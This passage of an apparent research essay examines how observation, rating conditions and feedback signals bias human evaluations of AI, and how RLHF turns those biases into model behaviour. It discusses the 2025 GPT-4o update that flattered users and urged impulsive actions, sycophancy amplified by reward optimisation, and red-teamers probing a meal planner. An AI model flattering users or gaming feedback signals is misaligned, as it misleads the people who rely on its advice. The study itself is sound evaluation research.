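If she keeps her threshold, 96% of her flags will be false alarms, although she is no worse at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. If she reacts to the false alarms by raising her threshold to 2.0, she will miss more than twice as many harmful outputs as before. Either way, her results on the red-team set are a poor guide to her performance on ordinary use.

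Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. People then found more rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms, as they would if they had merely lowered their threshold for reporting a target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding catch trials, which resemble gold items, did not improve the hit rate over having each case screened twice.

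Pay can help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal, though a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. A developer could therefore pay raters more for finding a rare kind of failure. But a bonus for every flag might only make them flag more readily, so it would be safer to pay it after a second person confirms the finding.

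All of this evidence comes from people looking for objects or signs of disease, not from people judging AI outputs. Some harmful replies are so blatant that any reader would notice them, however rare they are. With less blatant harms, rarity can also make raters object to more replies. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, lists among its topics "prevalence-induced concept change", a tendency to widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. A rater who no longer sees any bomb recipes might start to regard the blunt answer about the mole as harmful. Raters who move from red-team data to ordinary conversations could therefore both miss serious failures and object to trivial ones.

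### From a possible failure to a common one

A confirmed red-team finding shows that an AI can fail in a particular way. One example is enough for that, however eager the red-teamer was and however she was paid. But the share of attacks that succeed doesn't show how often ordinary users meet the failure, because red-teamers choose what to ask. The rate in ordinary use is a sum over every kind of request people make:

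failure rate in use = sum of (share of requests of that kind × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose red-teamers ask about skin moles in an unusual way 100 times, and the AI wrongly tells them not to see a doctor 30 times. If one in 10,000 real requests is like this and the AI fails on them equally often, this weakness causes three failures per 100,000 requests. If one in 100 is like this, it causes 300. The red-team result is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell which is true without knowing what users ask.

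A lack of findings also doesn't put an upper limit on how often the system fails in ordinary use. If a developer checks 300 ordinary requests chosen at random and correctly finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The same calculation doesn't work for 300 failed attacks, because they aren't a random sample of what users ask. Users may run into problems that no red-teamer thought of, or that none wanted on record.

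For some harms, the rate in ordinary use matters less. If an AI could give someone working instructions for a nerve agent, a single success would be serious even if no ordinary user ever asked. People who want such instructions also behave more like red-teamers than like patients, because they keep trying after a refusal. For everyday harms such as bad advice about a mole, a developer needs to know how many people are affected. NIST uses red-teaming to find out which bad outcomes are possible, and field tests to learn what people encounter in regular use and how often it helps or harms them.

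## How evaluations are made to resemble ordinary use

A contractor who compares the two mole answers didn't ask the question herself. She sees both answers at once, applies written criteria and works against a timer. A bad choice won't affect her health, and she never learns whether the patient had cancer. The patient reads one answer at their own pace to decide whether to ring the surgery, and may find out within weeks whether the advice was good.

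A developer can remove most of these differences and still record every judgement, so a task can become much more like ordinary use while people remain just as aware of being watched. A more realistic task still helps to show how much of the gap between raters and users comes from the task itself.

### What the differences do to a judgement

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested written criteria fairly directly. Workers from Prolific judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standard they thought important. A second group first checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false claims or refusing a reasonable request, and then gave an overall score. Both groups had instructions to imagine they were the chatbot's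 user.

The second group's scores followed the marked errors more closely than the first group's did. Hosking and colleagues take this to confirm that checking for errors primed people to weigh them. But some of that gap would have appeared without priming. In the second group, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so somebody who mistook a true claim for a false one would probably have lowered the score as well. The first group's scores were compared with errors that other people had marked.

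Average scores avoid this problem, because they don't depend on who marked the errors.

| Source of the text | Average score without checking for errors | Average score after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Existing texts, not by the models | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon came first among people who hadn't checked for errors, but among those who had, MPT came first and the existing texts fell from third place to last. Falcon's fall makes sense, since checkers marked texts as irrelevant or unfaithful to the request more than twice as often for Falcon as for MPT. But Command 6B had about as many of these errors as Falcon, and its score didn't fall. The changes are small and Hosking and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so the new order could be due to chance.

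People who scored freely gave little weight to the truth. Refusing to answer lowered a text's score most, and false claims lowered it much less. When people were asked to look for false claims, they missed most of them. In a second experiment, workers marked 4.3% of ordinary AI responses as factually wrong, but the researchers put the figure at 20.3% after carefully checking a sample. For responses the AI had been told to write assertively, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so they weren't a neutral standard, but the gap is very large. It suggests that a rater, like a patient, could trust the blunt mole answer partly because it sounds confident.

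Raters also don't judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that the same model had written to a different request. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a claim false. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, attribute such mistakes to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. They recommend splitting an answer into single factual claims and checking each one. This should catch more errors, but it makes the task even less like ordinary reading.

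Showing two answers together also changes the task. The hedged mole answer may seem thorough when read alone but long-winded next to a two-sentence answer. Hosking and colleagues cite RankME, a 2018 study of text-generating systems, which found that raters agreed most when they saw several texts for the same request and scored each one. High agreement helps a developer rank models, but a user who sees only one answer might never notice the differences that led raters to agree.

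Telling raters to imagine they asked the question is a weak substitute for having asked it, because a rater judging advice about a mole still can't see the mole. A researcher could measure the effect of having asked the question by showing the same pair of answers to the person who asked it and to a stranger. The closest evidence described so far on time limits comes from the ultimatum game, where people refused unfair offers more often under time pressure, but that task is very different from reading medical advice.

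People who only give an opinion may also prefer something that serves them badly. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu to a one-level menu, although they were much faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level menu. They suggest that the same could happen with an AI that drafts emails, since the drafts people like best may not save them the most time.

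### People's own conversations and code

The main designs for realistic evaluation each leave something artificial.

| Design | Own question | One answer at a time | Real stake | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own past conversations | Yes | Often not | Perhaps once, but it may have passed | Sometimes |
| Comparing answers inside a working tool | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Feedback button in a product | Yes | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
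| Field test with set tasks | In part | Yes | Little | No |
| Follow-up with users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simplest change is to have people rate answers to questions they really asked, so they don't have to guess what the asker meant or already knew. But they choose which conversations to hand over, and may share one about a recipe but withhold one about a mole on their skin. Their preferences can also still be unstable. In the study of people's ChatGPT histories described earlier, participants who judged the same pairs again three days later repeated only 68% of their choices.

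Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, compared AI models inside a code editor that programmers already use. Their free extension showed two continuations of the code a person was writing, each from a different model and in random order. The person could accept either with a keystroke or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counted as a vote, and over three months 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

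These programmers had no written criteria to follow, and took a median of seven seconds to choose. The code they chose went into their own projects, so a bad choice harmed their work. However, they were volunteers who wanted free access to leading models, and they still saw two suggestions where an ordinary tool shows one.

They also voted rarely, about once for every 390 of the more than 4.5 million suggestions the extension served. Someone who keeps typing may dislike both suggestions, be in a hurry or not have looked, and researchers can't tell which from the record. People voted less often when suggestions were slow to arrive, so Chi and colleagues chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They also showed neither suggestion until both were ready, so that people couldn't simply take the first to appear.

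The resulting ranking barely correlated with rankings from three standard coding tests (−0.15 to 0.10), but its correlation with the coding ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, was 0.62. With at most ten models to compare, 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ranking is of little use today because the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

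Which coding model people prefer depends partly on the task. Only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena was designing algorithms, the kind of problem that many coding tests contain. Chi and colleagues compared how often each model beat each of the others on different kinds of work. Moving from algorithms to building websites and the systems behind them changed 28 of 90 win rates substantially, while moving from Python to other programming languages changed only 6. If paid raters and ordinary users prefer different models, a developer should therefore check whether both groups were asking for the same things before attributing the difference to observation.

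A programmer may accept a suggestion that turns out not to help. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, measured help more directly by having 243 people write code with seven AI models, through either autocomplete or chat. People were more productive with models that did better on standard tests, but the gaps in productivity were not proportional to the gaps in test scores. A developer who chose a model for its much higher test score might therefore gain less than expected.

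*A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) reports that the RealHumanEval researchers randomly assigned 213 participants to seven conditions, one of them without any AI. Including a group without AI shows what the AI adds, which votes between two models can't do. It also lets researchers check whether the people who praise an assistant most are the ones it helps most. But the researchers set the tasks, so RealHumanEval measured results on artificial work. Copilot Arena recorded preferences on real work but didn't measure results.

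### Feedback buttons and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button collects judgements from people using a product for their own purposes. Most see only one answer, and no reviewer grades their rating. But clicking is optional, so the results depend heavily on who chooses to do it.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the blunt mole answer and 800 are satisfied with it, while another 1,000 receive the hedged answer and 700 are satisfied. In both groups, 2% of satisfied people click thumbs-up. The blunt answer makes some people angry, so 10% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down. Most people who dislike the hedged answer just close the window, and only 2% click thumbs-down.

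| Answer | Satisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of clicks that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 800 of 1,000 | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Hedged | 700 of 1,000 | 14 | 6 | 70% |

The hedged answer looks much better, even though fewer people liked it. Adding more users wouldn't correct this, because the same kinds of people would keep clicking.

Even if everyone clicked the button, it would record only what people liked at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

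The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Measures such as clicks on the feedback buttons, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new model.

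OpenAI's expert testers were less sure. These were experienced staff who talked to each new model at length and knew the company's written principles for its behaviour. Some said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The company chose to follow the positive results from users over the experts' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

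This case is a reason not to assume that feedback from ordinary use is more reliable. The users' approval was misleading, and the expert testers' unease turned out to be justified, even though they worked under conditions much further from ordinary use because their job was to find faults and they had written principles in mind.

The users' approval was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had used clicks both to train the model and to test it. If people tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, a model that has learned to agree will do well on that test whether or not its answers are good. Users' preferences between answers could have been skewed in the same way. A patient who writes "I'm sure this mole is nothing" may well prefer the answer that agrees, at least at the time. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI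 admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A single failure can't show that experts are usually right. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, and it wrote its account after everybody knew which signal to look for. Ordinary use also helped to reveal the problem, which a small test had missed. OpenAI finished the full release on a Friday and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

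OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. These volunteers may notice more than people who happen to click a button, but they will know they are testing and will probably be keener on AI than most users.

### Field tests in NIST's ARIA programme

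Feedback buttons miss people who never click them, but in a field test, a researcher can ask every participant the same questions. NIST's ARIA pilot included a field test, the red-teaming described earlier, and model testing, which used scripted prompts to confirm that each application could do what its developer claimed.

The three kinds of testing used the meal planner in very different ways. The script contained questions about how to make burgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then changed the requirements, for example to suit a vegetarian or somebody with a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to get the planner to suggest forbidden ingredients. Field testers read an instruction that began "Suppose you want to plan a meal" and used their own dietary needs or preferences. They could continue until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Before each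 task they had a free session on any topic, which may have reduced the novelty.

The scores below use the same risk scale as the red-teaming results, where higher scores are worse. NIST warns against comparing the three applications with one another because their tasks differed, so scores should be compared only within each row.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
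| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts and best in field testing, while the TV guide did the reverse. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers several explanations for the meal planner's results. Its users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, it may have handled isolated automated prompts badly, or the script may have been a poor imitation of what people ask. The script was also short, so a few bad answers could have produced the high score. NIST used the highest of the three scores as the overall score, so the scripted prompts alone determined the meal planner's 6.30.

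Users and annotators can judge the same conversation differently, as they did with the TV guide. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers, for a risk score of 0, while annotators who read the same conversations scored rule-breaking at 3.26. Both could be right, because the testers were asked only about spoilers, and withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules. The testers typically gave middling ratings for how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers were, as they might if the guide had told them too little. But a person who has never watched a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler, just as a patient may not know that an answer about a mole has left out a warning sign. Asking users whether they noticed a problem can therefore miss problems that only an expert would see.

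The pilot also had only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers, according to *Branching Out*, although NIST had described field testing as a source of large numbers of human interactions. A problem that none of the 19 field testers encountered could still affect about 15% of users. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that many more people, 457, enrolled in the red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States. Greenberg and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty of the scores and advise against using them to rank models. The pilot is better evidence that the three kinds of testing can disagree than of how safe any of the applications was.

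A field test like this is in some ways less realistic than collecting feedback through a button. The testers planned a trip because NIST asked them to, and may never have meant to take it. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

### Waiting for the outcome

NIST's questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the series. A later message could have asked whether they did, and how it went. By then, people would know things they couldn't judge on the day. First impressions also fade. Elangovan and colleagues, summarizing research on product design, note that an attractive appearance strongly influences people at first or in a single test, but over time matters much less than ease of use. Fluent, friendly writing might have a similar early advantage.

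A developer could track the outcome for code without asking anybody. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how much of an accepted suggestion remains in the program later. This would distinguish code that somebody kept from code that only looked right for seven seconds. The measure is imperfect because people also delete good code when plans change and keep bad code when nobody notices the fault.

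Medical outcomes are harder to use, because serious ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 people with a changing mole read the blunt answer and another 1,000 read the hedged one, and ten people in each group have melanoma. Of those who read the blunt advice to see a doctor this week, 90% go. The hedged answer includes that advice near the end, and 70% go. Doctors then see nine of the ten melanomas in the first group and seven in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference in how many people saw a doctor, 900 versus 700, is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer will therefore often learn more from what people did next than from their medical outcomes, provided that experts agree on what they should have done.

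Knowing the outcome can also distort what people think of the advice. Most of these patients will learn that their mole was harmless, and some may then decide that the answer worried them for nothing, even though seeing a doctor was the right thing to do. The people who reply to a message weeks later also won't be typical, because those who forgot the conversation have little reason to reply and those who have just started cancer treatment may have more urgent concerns.

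### The limit set by consent

The most realistic study would follow people who didn't know they were in one. Researchers usually can't do this, because they need people's consent to read their medical questions or private code. Once people consent, they know someone is interested in what they do.

*Into the wild*, by Brown, Reeves and Sherwood, shows how much this can matter outside a laboratory. They lent 20 people phones with a photo-sharing app for two to four weeks, mainly to find out how people behave in such trials. The participants carried the phones in daily life and could use the app as they liked. In interviews afterwards, many said they used it out of obligation to the researchers. They looked for things to photograph, encouraged one another to take part and apologised for not commenting more. Some sorted their photos by whether they were relevant to the study.

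The app didn't use AI, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't know about the trial. The interviewers also asked directly about expectations, which may have encouraged participants to present themselves as helpful. Most groups had a personal link to the researchers, such as a relative or a shared sports club, so they probably felt more obliged than strangers would. But the same effect could easily occur in a chatbot trial. A participant who asks about a mole because the researchers need medical questions isn't using the chatbot as a worried patient would, even at home on her own phone.

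ARIA's field testers had similar reasons to be helpful. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Field Testers* repeated the invitation given to red-teamers and told field testers that their insights were needed. This describes the study fairly, and it may also encourage people to look harder for faults than they would in ordinary use.

Researchers can weaken the effect of being observed without deceiving anybody. They can ask for consent once, well before collecting the data they plan to analyse, and then leave people alone long enough to get used to the arrangement. They can tell people that they will study a random sample of conversations without marking which ones. They can also use records of what people do anyway instead of questionnaires that remind them of the study. Copilot Arena came close to this, because people voted as part of their normal work. But a participant who has forgotten about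 a study for months may still remember it when typing something embarrassing.

Asking for consent also affects who takes part. Copilot Arena's privacy settings let programmers restrict what the researchers could see, and those working on confidential code had the most reason to do so. People with embarrassing symptoms have similar reasons to refuse a study of medical chats. Researchers can't simply check whether the people who refused would have judged the answers differently, because that would mean studying them without permission.

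## How to measure the effect, and how it reaches a trained model

Researchers usually can't study people who don't know about the study, so an experiment on the observation effect has to compare stronger observation with weaker observation. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study of health workers in Tanzania, notes that it is hard to measure such an effect without causing it. It adds that earlier studies of medical consultations usually compared behaviour before and after observation began, and other things could have changed over the same period.

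Random assignment avoids that weakness. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes how Schwartz and colleagues sent a random sample of electricity customers five postcards that told them, and then reminded them, that they were in a study of household electricity use. The reminders were associated with a 2.7% fall in monthly use. The postcards changed only what customers knew about being studied, and an experiment could change only that for raters too.

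### An experiment that changes only the observation

Suppose a developer has 200 medical questions, each with a blunt answer and a hedged one, and 300 raters who are new to the project. Each rater compares the answers to 20 questions drawn at random. Everyone gets the same criteria, timer and flat fee. Similarly, the crowd-labelling experiments in *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) had everyone in an experiment label the same image, so that a difference between groups could come only from what the researchers had varied.

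A computer then randomly assigns each rater one of two notices. One is "We will analyse your choices together with other people's." The other is "A member of our team will read your choices when you finish." Both have to be true, so someone must read the second group's choices. The notices should be equally prominent, because showing a warning banner to only one group might change behaviour whatever the banner says. Neither should hint at what the reader likes, and the bounding method described earlier can show how much any remaining hint matters.

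Both groups also learn that their choices can't affect their pay or future work. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having a reader, without the fear of losing work. To measure the effect of that fear too, a developer needs another group whose future work does depend on the review.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind on writers. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and 12 of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Other people then read pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach kept the task the same for both groups, described the study to volunteers only as research on how people use AI writing tools, and asked about its purpose last.

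The result is much weaker than its *p*-value of 0.0002 suggests. That calculation treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involve only 41 texts, so one unusually natural writer could have influenced a large share of them. Tabach also assigned people to the two groups alternately rather than at random.

The experiment on raters should include hidden repeats. If each rater sees four of her pairs again, each group of 150 provides 600 repeats, enough to detect a difference in self-consistency of about 8 percentage points. If raters are more consistent under review, they could be reading more carefully, or they could be picking the hedged answer every time. Expert verdicts on some of the pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

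Researchers also have to count the people who drop out. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), a field experiment on online workers who marked cells in images, found that precise marking was 7.2% lower in a group who knew that nobody would check their work. But 4% more people dropped out of that group, and the researchers presumed that those people would have done far worse work, which would make the true gap larger. The task had a right answer, so the result is better evidence about effort than about preference.

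At the end, the researchers ask the rater an open question about what the study was for. Then they ask whether she thought anyone would read her choices. Asking this earlier would remind the weaker group that somebody might read them. The researchers then explain the purpose and let people withdraw their data. They should analyse everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, because dropping raters who forgot about the reader would leave a more attentive group on one side of the comparison.

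### Separate groups, or each rater in both conditions

The researchers could instead have each rater work under both notices, with different questions under each. Comparing each rater with herself removes differences between raters, such as how much they like blunt answers. But a rater who sees the notice change can guess what the study is about. Her behaviour may also carry over, as it did for people who had trained an AI in the Treiman experiments. For example, a rater who has been reading carefully for a reviewer may keep doing so after the reviewer has gone.

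Separate groups are therefore safer for a first experiment, though they need more people. A compromise is to randomise which notice each person sees first and switch notices halfway. The first half compares separate groups, and researchers can use the second half to see whether the effect carries over.

### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose 60% of raters under the weaker cue choose the blunt answer, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of finding this one if it exists. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

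*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

Judgements by one rater aren't independent, because somebody who likes blunt answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of *ρ*, and each rater makes *m* of them, the researchers must multiply the total by the design effect:

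1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between judgements by the same rater, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,980 judgements, or about 150 raters.

| Judgements per rater | Judgements per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 5 | 1,840 | 370 |
| 20 | 2,980 | 150 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 90 |

Having each rater label more pairs soon stops helping. Even with thousands of pairs per rater, each group would need at least 77 raters. If each rater instead made 10 judgements under each notice, about 146 raters in total could be enough, compared with 300 in separate groups. That assumes that nothing carries over from one notice to the other and that observation affects everyone by the same amount.

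The 5-point difference is a guess, because the studies that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed give little idea of how large an observation effect to expect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% would take only about 17 raters per group, while detecting a fall from 60% to 58% would take more than 900. The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption. If it were 0.20, each group would need about 370 raters instead of 150. A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the developer pays for the full experiment.

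With 200 questions, each pair of answers gets about 15 judgements per group. If all the raters judged the same 20 questions, the researchers would learn more about those 20 but have less reason to expect the same result on other questions.

### How a shifted label becomes a shifted score

A difference of a few points in preference labels matters because of how developers turn the labels into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

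*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference counts. Training the reward model is, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "logistic regression on reward differences". In other words, the developer adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For a single pair of answers with a share *p* of raters preferring A, the best-fitting difference is

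*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose routine users would prefer the blunt mole answer 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels would learn to score the blunt answer higher than the hedged one, by ln(0.60 / 0.40) = +0.41. If raters who expect a review choose the blunt answer only 45% of the time, the difference becomes ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20, and the reward model scores the hedged answer higher.

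More labels from the same raters don't correct this. With 100 labels, there is about a 13% chance that a majority will favour the blunt answer and give the right ranking by luck. With 10,000, the chance is practically zero. The extra labels only make the reward model's estimate of the observed raters' preference more precise. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) remarks that researchers often treat systematic bias in raters as a flaw that better auditing and data collection can fix. Better collection could fix this bias, but only if it changed the conditions of observation.

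The same shift wouldn't reverse the ranking in every pair. If 90% of users preferred the blunt answer and observation lowered that to 75%, the score difference would halve, from 2.20 to 1.10, but the blunt answer would still rank higher. Observation changes a comparison only if it favours one kind of answer. If it made raters mark every answer one point lower, the differences between scores would stay the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models trained on graded preferences, whose benchmark results barely changed under a systematic shift in the ratings.

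### What training does with the difference

Training can make a small preference much larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the idealised version of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the trained system's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by *e* to the power *βr*, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how hard the developer optimises for high scores.

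Suppose the system can give only the two mole answers and starts out equally likely to give either. With *β* = 1, it would give the blunt answer 60% of the time after training on the users' labels and 45% after training on the observed raters' labels, exactly matching each group's labels. With *β* = 5, the figures would be 88% and 27%. The 15-point gap in the labels would become a 61-point gap in the system's behaviour.

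Shapira and colleagues prove that whether sycophancy rises under weak optimisation depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where the user suggested something false. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

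This experiment began with finished reward models, so it doesn't show that biased raters caused the scores. The proofs also assume unlimited data and ideal training. But the mathematics doesn't depend on why raters favour an answer, so it would apply if raters favoured hedged answers when observed, as well as when they favour agreement.

### Random mistakes, and labels swapped on purpose

Random mistakes have a different effect because they change labels in both directions. If a developer swapped a share *e* of the users' labels at random, the share preferring the blunt answer would become 0.60 − 0.20*e*.

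| Labels | Share preferring the blunt answer | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Routine users | 60% | +0.41 |
| Users' labels, 20% swapped at random | 56% | +0.24 |
| Users' labels, 40% swapped at random | 52% | +0.08 |
| Observed raters | 45% | −0.20 |

Random swaps shrink the difference, but they don't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. Lowering the blunt answer's share to 45% would take random swaps in 75% of labels, while a shared bias would have the same effect if 15 in every 100 raters switched from the blunt answer to the hedged one. With random mistakes, more labels also help the developer see that 52% is a real majority. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance followed the same general trend with more data even when noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The researchers think that reward models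 just need more labels for such noise to average out.

Wu, who ran the swapped-choice experiment described earlier, also tested how corrupted labels affect reward models. He trained two models on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. He then measured the "reward signal", the average score of preferred answers minus that of rejected ones, on pairs whose labels he had not swapped.

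Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the signal for DeBERTa, and swapping about 33% halved it for Gemma. Ordinary accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice the loss. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

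In the mole example, swapping 25% of labels at random would turn 60% into 55% and halve the score difference, from 0.41 to 0.20, but the same answer would still win. A well-fitted reward model should become less confident when its labels are less reliable, so losing half the signal is less serious than it sounds. It is more worrying that swapping 10% of labels changed which answer DeBERTa scored higher in about 11% of the test pairs. Its accuracy fell by less than one point, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

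Wu also checked whether the damage would affect the answers a system gives. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests, used the corrupted reward models to select among them, and judged the selections with the uncorrupted model. With half the labels swapped, selecting the top-scoring answer was no better than selecting at random. Yet the corrupted model's scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so the process looked successful.

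Random swaps only partly imitate a shared bias. They made Wu's models less confident overall but didn't teach them an inverted ranking, which a shared bias can do on close pairs. Wu's models were also tested against uncorrupted labels. A developer whose test labels come from the same observed raters lacks that check. In the mole example, a reward model that always favours the hedged answer would agree with 55% of observed raters, the best possible score, but with only 40% of routine users.

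In another of Wu's tests, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest, and almost destroyed the signal in both models. This test is a little closer to the problem, because observation probably also has most influence on close pairs. But observation would push those pairs towards one kind of answer, which Wu's swaps did not do.

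### The hypothesis about strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained psychological strain biases raters toward answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay any advice. Strained raters might share vendors, schedules and upsetting material, so their preferences could shift together.

In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from strained raters, whose choices shift by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, which adds 0.12 to the score difference. With *β* = 5, a system choosing between two answers would give the favoured one 65% of the time. The figures are invented, but they show that a minority of affected raters could be enough to change the system's answers. Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within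 each group, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise, but the 3-point bias would remain even if the raters were independent.

The proposal is still a hypothesis. Most of the evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that such strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their total exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires access to raters' records. The others concern the finished models. For example, affected models should be unusually validating in response to grief or loneliness but not to neutral questions.

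Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. It would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether strain caused that style. A company may have wanted its model to be warm, and GPT-4o, another AI model, supplied preference ratings for part of Tulu's training. An experiment on raters would be more informative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing neutral with deliberately stressful conditions, after an ethical review. A developer that already gives raters distressing material could randomise whether they label ordinary pairs before or after it, so that the experiment adds no further distressing material.

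### Correcting labels that are already biased

Reweighting is the simplest correction. Suppose 8,000 labels come from reviewed raters and 45% of those labels favor the blunt answer, while 2,000 come from raters under lighter observation and 60% of those favor it. Overall, 48% of the labels favor the blunt answer. If the developer counts each lightly observed label four times, the share rises to 52.5% and the blunt answer becomes the preferred one. But reweighting can only change the balance between conditions already in the data. If every rater expected a review, giving more weight to older raters, or to those who label the same item consistently, wouldn't show what any of them would have chosen without one.

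The developer could instead model the condition, by adding a term for observation to the score difference:

learned difference = *d* − *b* × *o*

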